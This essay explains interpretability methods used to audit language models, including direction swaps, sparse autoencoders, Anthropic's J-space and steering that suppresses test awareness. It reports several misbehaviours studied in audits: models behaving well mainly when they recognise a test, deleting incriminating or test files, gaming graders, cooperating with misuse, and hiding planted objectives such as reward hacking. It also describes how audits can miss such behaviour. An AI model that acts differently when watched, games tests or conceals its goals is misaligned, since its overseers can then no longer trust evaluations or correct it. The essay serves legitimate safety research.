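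In a layer of 4,096 units, a randomly chosen direction has a small component along every unit. Suppose that one feature and 25 others are active with equal strength, all in random directions. A weighted sum over $m$ of the units detects the first feature with a signal-to-noise ratio of about $\sqrt{m/25}$. With all 4,096 units the ratio is 12.8. With 40 units it is about 1.3, so interference from the other features is nearly as large as the signal. A ratio of ten requires 2,500 units. Real features needn't point in random directions, and some line up with single units. But when features are spread out like this, no small set of units can screen off the input. A few directions might still do so, because the strength along each direction is a single number that can be fixed, even though it depends on every unit.

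### Swapping a direction between two runs

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a direction carries a particular variable. They write a simple algorithm, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and check that replacing a variable's value has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. In the addition example from the Stanford AI Lab, the algorithm adds two of three numbers and then adds the third. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these replacements after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. It can be low even for a network that answers every ordinary question correctly.

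Suppose that two units store the partial sum $p$ and the third number $w$ as

$$h = p\,(0.6,\, 0.8) + w\,(-0.8,\, 0.6).$$

For the inputs 1, 3, 5 we have $p = 4$ and $w = 5$, so the units' activations are (−1.6, 6.2). For 4, 5, 6 they are (0.6, 10.8). Replacing $p = 4$ in the first run with $p = 9$ from the second should change the output from 9 to 14. Copying the first unit's activation from the second run gives 8.56 instead, and copying the second unit's gives 15.44. An experimenter who tested only single units would conclude that the network doesn't compute the partial sum. Copying only the component along (0.6, 0.8) gives the activations (1.4, 10.2) and the expected output of 14.

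The paper *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search, or DAS, to find such directions automatically. If $P$ is the projection onto a candidate subspace, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The program keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the subspace by gradient descent until the outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions on many pairs of inputs. Researchers then measure accuracy on new pairs. For a ten-dimensional subspace of 4,096 units, gradient descent has to fit about 41,000 numbers, which takes little compute compared with training a sparse autoencoder.

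Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, considers it the best method for locating a known concept. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, he explains that the experimenter has to choose which layer and position the original version searches. A later project, HyperDAS, trains a second network to choose the location from a description in ordinary language, but at the time of the talk it had succeeded only in a very simple setting. With either version, the experimenter must already have an algorithm in mind, so DAS can't reveal a variable that nobody thought to look for.

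### Directions that pass the test for the wrong reason

A successful swap may not use the network's normal route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described the problem in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. A small network is enough to show it. The input $x$ is 0 or 1, and there are three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output never depends on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is 0 on every input, so the network computes $y$ entirely through $h_3$. Suppose we swap the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, which doesn't involve $h_3$. With a base input of 0 and a source input of 1, the three units change from (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0), and the output becomes 1, as if the direction carried $x$. With the inputs reversed, the output becomes 0. The swap has this effect because the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs moves $h_2$ to a value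 that no input produces, and $h_2$ affects the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported such directions in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John, and in factual recall. They check for the illusion by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore. In the example, this leaves only $h_2$, which is the same in both runs, so the swap has no effect.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also rules out explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and desirable. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement matters less to someone who only wants to control the output, since the swap does control it. But an auditor who wants to know how the network normally computes the output should at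 least check whether the part of a direction that affects the output varies across ordinary inputs.

A more general problem arises when researchers search beyond straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction allows them to use a second neural network to translate between hidden states and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, some translation of this kind matches any network to any algorithm. If every input produces a different hidden state, a flexible enough translation can recover the input from the hidden state and calculate the hypothesis's variables. After a swap, it can choose a hidden state from which the later layers produce the predicted answer. The translation then does the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. In one experiment, Sutter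 and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy on the Mary-and-John task with language models whose weights were random.

Limiting the search to rotations, as DAS does, avoids this extreme, but the result depends on the assumption that networks store their variables along straight directions. Testing on new inputs helps expose a translation that has memorised its training pairs. An auditor can also repeat the search on a network with random weights and disregard any finding that also appears there.

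### The independence assumption in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders find candidate directions without a hypothesis. During training, the penalty that keeps the features sparse adds up separately over token positions. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that this is equivalent to looking for the most probable feature strengths $z_1, \dots, z_T$ under the prior

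$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)},$$

where $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ its weight. The product treats the features at each position as independent of those at every other position, and assumes that the typical number of active features stays constant throughout the text.

Neither assumption fits language models. In two pretrained models, Lubana and colleagues found that the activations at the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current token's activation. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space would explain about 12 per cent. They also found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily through a text.

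The resulting features can still be dependent under this prior, because the activations already contain information from the context. But training gives the autoencoder no reason to describe neighbouring positions consistently. Mencattini and colleagues make the same argument about vision models, which process images in small patches. Shuffling the patches' activations doesn't change the autoencoder's loss. They found that one object is often divided among several features, each with gaps where another is active instead. Relatedly, Lubana and colleagues prove that if the number of features an autoencoder can use at once is smaller than the activations' local dimension, it must assign different sets of features to some nearly identical activations.

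In an audit, holding one feature fixed may therefore fix only part of a concept. Probability estimates that treat the parts as independent can also be far too low, as in the earlier example of three conditions with a shared trigger.

Both groups propose replacements. Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that the context predicts and a new part, and require only the new part to be sparse and independent over time. They report that the predictable part follows events in a story and reflects the correct parse of sentences that mislead the reader at first. Mencattini and colleagues divide the features of each image patch into a smooth part, which resembles that of neighbouring patches, and a local part. On artificial data with known features, their version recovered the features better than a standard autoencoder in 288 of 300 settings. This test favoured their method because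 the data had the smooth-and-local structure that the method assumes. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, the features matched objects and regions better for all four types of autoencoder, but reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

Geiger's objection in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* would apply to these versions too. An autoencoder learns only from the activations that ordinary inputs produce, not from the results of interventions, so there is no particular reason to expect its features to be the variables the network uses.

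### A shared set of directions in Claude

The strongest evidence that a small set of directions carries an important part of the computation comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions linked to what a model could output. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect its final value at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. Combining this average with the matrix that produces token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. Unlike Golden's matrices, which reproduce a model's output on one prompt, these averages apply to every prompt but don't reproduce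 any output exactly.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space (J for Jacobian) as the set of activations that are sums of a few such directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were active at a typical position, and they accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variance of the activations.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped an activation's strengths along two of them. If an activation has a strength of 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", the swap makes them 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent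 in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the "spider" direction probably doesn't affect the answer just because it overlaps with the "8" direction.

Another experiment comes close to testing for screening off. The researchers built representations of concepts without using the J-space, then split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance when the model named something it had been asked to think of, and roughly 10 to 15 per cent in the two-step questions.

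| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part clamped | 0% | 6% |

For naming, a swap was successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. For the questions, the new answer had to be the most likely output. In the last row, the researchers held the concept's J-space strengths at their values from an unaltered run, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept into the J-space. This removed most of the remainder's effect. For these tasks, a small part of the representation carries nearly all of the information that affects the answer.

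The same directions also affect the answers to different kinds of question. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent changed each answer to the one for China. Across 16 such relations, including some about months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose directions were only weakly active before the swap.

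However, some of what the model does depends on information about the input that is outside the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space on the tokens of a question about a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage under the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, changing the count of a line's length in the J-space at every position changed the model's answer about the length from 46 to 65, but not where it broke the next line. The information needed to break the line was therefore elsewhere in the activations.

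Removing the ten strongest directions at every position also affected some tasks far more than others. Removing them over the widest range of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. Anthropic accordingly says in its summary of the work that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts or using correct grammar.

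Twenty-five directions are also far too many for cutset conditioning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{100}$ ways to choose 25 of them, even ignoring their strengths. Each position in the text also has its own set. Many of these combinations would never occur, because related concepts appear together. When the model read a list of animals, nearly all 80 words on the list soon became active, including those it hadn't yet read. When it read unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

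*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments from outside researchers invited by Anthropic. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of a global workspace in the brain, where many specialised processes share a small amount of information. They call the finding a landmark, but think that 25 directions may amount to a single state of mind. They also note that the J-space has no units of its own. Its directions overlap on the same units that carry everything else, so it is no easier to isolate by choosing units than any other features in superposition. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, whereas the original experiments used only Anthropic's own models.

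Gurnee and colleagues also note that each direction stands for one token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears in pieces, and a list of active tokens doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. They can't make sense of some lists or predict which computations will use the J-space, and they warn that a harmful behaviour practised often enough in training might bypass it. Auditors can still clamp these directions to see what changes, but the model may be doing something suspicious even when these directions show no sign of it.

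### Natural latents

Whether a small separating set exists at all depends partly on the data. John Wentworth and David Lorell have developed a theory of when it does, based on what they call natural latents. Suppose that a system has several parts, $X_1, X_2, \dots, X_n$. A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given $\Lambda$, the parts are independent of one another.
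- Redundancy: each part by itself is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

The weather in the alarm example meets the mediation condition, since the two sensors are independent given the weather. It fails the redundancy condition, because a single sensor gives the wrong weather 20 per cent of the time. With 100 such sensors in two groups of 50, a majority vote in either group would be wrong about twice in a million days. The weather would then be very nearly a natural latent of the two groups.

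The two conditions together make the variable essentially unique. Let $\Lambda$ satisfy mediation for two parts, and let $\Lambda'$ be any quantity that someone could calculate exactly from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone. Given $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so the value calculated from one must be independent of the value calculated from the other. But the two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Knowing $\Lambda$ therefore fixes $\Lambda'$. If mediation holds only approximately, the same reasoning gives

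$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda),$$

so the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ is no larger than the dependence that $\Lambda$ leaves between the parts. Two natural latents of the same system must determine each other. This would explain why a person and a neural network that learn from the same world might arrive at the same variables, and it gives researchers some reason to hope that a network's internal variables will make sense to them.

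Not every system has a natural latent. For example, three bits have none if the first two are random and the third is their XOR. Any two of the bits are independent, so the only quantity that each bit could determine by itself is a constant, and conditioning on a constant doesn't make the three bits independent. A natural latent can also be too large to be useful. If two parts of a system are identical copies of a long text, the latent is the whole text.

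The theorem is about variables in the data. It doesn't show that a trained network stores them or uses them to compute its output. Showing this still takes interventions like those on the J-space. The redundancy condition is also a problem for audits, because the variables that the theory expects people and networks to share may leave out the ones that cause rare failures. The topic and language of a long prompt are good candidates for natural latents, since both are evident from almost any part of it. A trigger phrase that occurs once isn't a good candidate, because the rest of the prompt gives no sign of it.

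## Clamping internal features when auditing language models

If a direction in a model's activations represents a concept, an auditor can change the activations along it while the model writes, and read the output to see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic did this in the global workspace study and does it in safety audits of its commercial models, mainly to find out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Unlike most methods so far, this one doesn't make the rest of the network simpler to analyse.

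### How the procedure works

The auditor first needs a direction, which can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a pair of prompts that differ in a single respect. For example, one prompt states that the assistant is being tested and the other that it is having a conversation. Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's gives a direction $d$, which the auditor hopes represents being tested and little else.

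The auditor then changes the activations $h$ during generation. Let $\hat d$ be $d$ scaled to length 1. Clamping sets the strength along $\hat d$ to a chosen value $c$, while steering shifts it by a fixed amount $k$:

$$h_{\text{clamped}} = h + (c - \hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h - k\,\hat d.$$

Suppose the strength is 3 on one token and 0 on another. Clamping at 0 makes it 0 on both. Steering with $k = 2$ gives 1 and −2, and there may be no input that produces a strength of −2. Anthropic's audits use steering, so they weaken a representation without holding it at a fixed value.

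Finally, the auditor runs the same prompts on the unmodified model, and again with random directions of the same size. The random directions show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all.

Clamping and steering are both interventions. Suppose that a model seems to recognise 800 of 1,000 prompts as tests. An auditor who conditions on non-recognition looks only at the other 200, which may differ in other ways, such as by containing less obviously harmful requests. Steering keeps all 1,000 prompts, which avoids this problem. But suppose the model fails on 5 per cent of the steered runs. The auditor can't conclude that it would fail on 5 per cent of prompts that it doesn't recognise as tests, because steering may have created a state that no prompt produces.

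### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports tests of a model released in 2025, describes the procedure in the most detail. The main evaluation used 100 "honeypots", artificial scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the scenario might be a test in over 80 per cent of cases and never took a misaligned action.

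Researchers suppressed 14 directions that seemed related to testing. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts. Suppressing each direction made the model mention testing less often. The rate of misaligned actions mostly stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 per cent, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent. Suppressing ten random features, matched in size to the selected ones, produced no misaligned actions.

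The largest effect is unlikely to be due to chance. If steering made no difference, all eight failures would fall among the 100 steered runs, and none among the 100 unsteered runs, only about once in 300 times. Such a result is less surprising when it is the best of 14 directions, but none of the ten tests of random features produced one.

The effect was weaker on other evaluations. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, misaligned actions rose from none to one or a few. Even three would be weak evidence, because if steering had no effect, all three would still fall among the steered runs by chance 12 per cent of the time. On a test involving financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero.

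Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, so its evaluations may underestimate the risk in real use. It found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. When steered, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios instead of pursuing its own goals. Its rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots also stayed below that of the older Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11 per cent. The comparison was hard on Sonnet 4.5, because Sonnet 4 ran without steering and might also have done worse with it.

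Anthropic repeated the procedure on later models. In its automated audits, another AI system plays the user and simulates any tool results, and a model then scores the conversation.

| Model | Evaluation | Suppressing test awareness | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Honeypots | From 0 to at most 8–9% | Stayed at 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | Automated audits | Modest rise in misbehaviour | Similar but weaker rise |
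| Opus 4.5 | Blackmail scenarios | Slight rise for some directions | No rise |
| Opus 4.6 | Automated audits | Moderate rise for one of four directions | Much smaller effect |
| Opus 4.6 | Sabotage, framing and blackmail scenarios | Stayed near 0 | Stayed near 0 |
| Mythos Preview (early version) | Automated audits | Moderate rise for all three directions | Smaller or no clear effect |

Before training Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed some training material that it suspected of making models reason about tests. Steering had a smaller effect on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that recognising tests affects Opus 4.5's behaviour less, but acknowledges that the directions and evaluations differed between the two models.

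In Opus 4.6, released in 2026, the largest increases were in cooperation with misuse by users and with harmful instructions from developers. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Or it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users and the tests would be accurate. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the second explanation shouldn't be very difficult to test. One way would be to check whether the same direction is active during real misuse attempts.

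For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again found that steering had its largest effect on cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

In all these audits, the developer chose the directions, ran the tests and interpreted the results. In other related research, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that steering test awareness can change whether models comply with harmful requests.

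### Finding behaviours that researchers have planted

Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a commercial model should find. Researchers can instead plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

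Four teams and one model are too few to compare auditing methods, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess by one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 combinations.

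The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times in each configuration and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right, so the scores don't penalise wrong guesses.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
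| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | no | 53.2% |
| Completing a given opening, with many generated prompts | no | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | no | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The first three tools help because a second model writes varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

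Five of the tools used activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, and they lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Future models that conceal something might resemble any of these groups, so the one favourable average is not a good reason to rely on internal tools.

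Only two of the five tools changed the activations. One steered the model toward honesty. The other used a direction that distinguishes openings likely to produce a confession from ordinary ones. This second tool was among the best internal tools on the easier models. The sparse autoencoder tool only listed active features, so its results don't measure how useful clamping them would be.

That tool gave little benefit overall, but it helped in one case, with models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. In one version, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which had listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. With each of two tools that used generated prompts, the agent found it in 15 of 16. In another case, the autoencoder listed features for programming competitions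 in a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

Steering toward honesty did worse than chat alone because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions. A confession made under steering therefore needs to be checked. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training, because the narrow training used to plant them changes only a small part of a model's representations. They tested the tools mainly on versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

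### Side effects and partial control

A shift has no visible effect if it is too weak and makes the model write nonsense if it is too strong. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic shifted the activations at the middle layer by 25 per cent of their average length, roughly the largest shift that rarely produced strange output. At this strength, the model did about as well as before on two sets of biology questions. Opus 4.6 also passed this check with a shift applied at every layer, set at 10 per cent of the middle layer's average activation length and scaled for each layer. The two percentages aren't comparable, because shifts at successive layers can add up in the residual stream.

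The biology scores suggest that steering leaves factual knowledge intact, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure judgement over a long task. In one of Sonnet 4.5's honeypots, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files. With the testing direction suppressed, it deleted them without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that the steering may simply have made the model reason less well. It also excluded garbled transcripts from its analysis, which can change the reported rate. If 20 of 100 steered runs are garbled and 4 of the other 80 are bad, the rate is 5 per cent, but only for the prompts on which the model stayed coherent.

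A shift of 25 per cent can also push the model well outside its normal range. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a strength of about 1/64 along any one direction, and a shift of 0.25 is 16 times that. Strengths along directions that represent real concepts probably vary more, so an auditor should compare the steered strengths with those on ordinary prompts. In the Opus 4.5 audits, suppressing random features also increased misbehaviour, which is direct evidence of a problem. Anthropic attributes part of the effect of steering to this kind of disturbance.

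Random directions can also be too weak a control. Most of them may have little effect on later layers, while suppressing any direction that the model uses heavily might disrupt its behavior, whatever the direction represents. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic used directions from pairs of meaningful but irrelevant sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. These are better controls, though a concept that the model uses as heavily as the concept of being tested would be better still. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, the random features matched the selected features in size, but not the directions from pairs of prompts. The run in which the model deleted the files used a direction from a pair of prompts, so it has no control of equal size.

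A single direction may also represent only part of a concept, or parts of several. Four directions for test awareness had different effects on Opus 4.6, and only one clearly changed its behaviour in the automated audits. A direction might also combine recognising a test with behaving ethically. If these two concepts have perpendicular directions and the combined direction points equally along both, subtracting 1 unit of it from an activation reduces the activation's component along each by about 0.71. The model may then misbehave for a reason unrelated to tests. Anthropic considers this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5 because neither the prompts nor the feature labels mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

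Sometimes the sparse autoencoder has no feature for auditors to clamp. In one training run, Mythos Preview deleted a test file and never mentioned that this might affect its grade. A program that describes activations in words found signs of reasoning about a grader on about 10 per cent of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for this reasoning, and Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. Nobody tested whether the reasoning affected what the model did.

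Test awareness can also survive steering. Anthropic used a similar program on Opus 4.6 in the blackmail scenarios. Under steering, the model almost never mentioned tests, but its activations still showed signs fairly often that it recognised one. The near-zero rate of blackmail under steering is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose steering removes the awareness in 30 per cent of runs, and the model would misbehave in 10 per cent of those and in none of the others. The overall rate would be 3 per cent, and an auditor who tried 50 runs would see no failures about 22 per cent of the time.

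### Using a steered failure as a lead

These problems make it hard to estimate how often a model fails without steering, but an auditor looking for unknown problems doesn't need that estimate yet, so steering can still be useful. Ordinary tests of Sonnet 4.5 on the honeypots found no failures, while steering produced several and suggested what to investigate next. Anthropic took the results as a reason to build more realistic tests.

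The failure still needs confirmation, because a strong enough intervention can force almost any output, as WASD did by fixing one to three units. The failure is more convincing if steering in random directions doesn't produce it and the strengths used for steering also occur on ordinary prompts. The best confirmation is an ordinary prompt that produces the same behaviour without steering. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent used the autoencoder's features to decide what to ask about, and the model's answers then revealed the bias.

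Without such a prompt, an auditor can look for natural variation in the feature. Anthropic did this with an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, using ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of four test-awareness features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This is conditioning, so it describes states the model really reaches, but other differences between the responses could explain the correlation. The result supports the steering results but suggests that these features account for only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

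How often a behaviour occurs in real use depends on how often the relevant states occur there. In the automated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, mostly without any mention in the text. In about 2,700 turns from its employees' use of Claude Code, a programming tool, the figure was about 0.3 per cent. Suppressing test awareness therefore makes the audits resemble ordinary use in one respect. But the coding sessions rarely involve the high stakes of the audits, and the steered activations may differ from those of a model without test awareness.

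A more direct check is to steer a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models that act differently when they are being evaluated. If suppressing test awareness in such a model makes it act as it does outside evaluations, and about as often, that would be a reason to trust the method on a model whose behaviour in real use nobody has observed.
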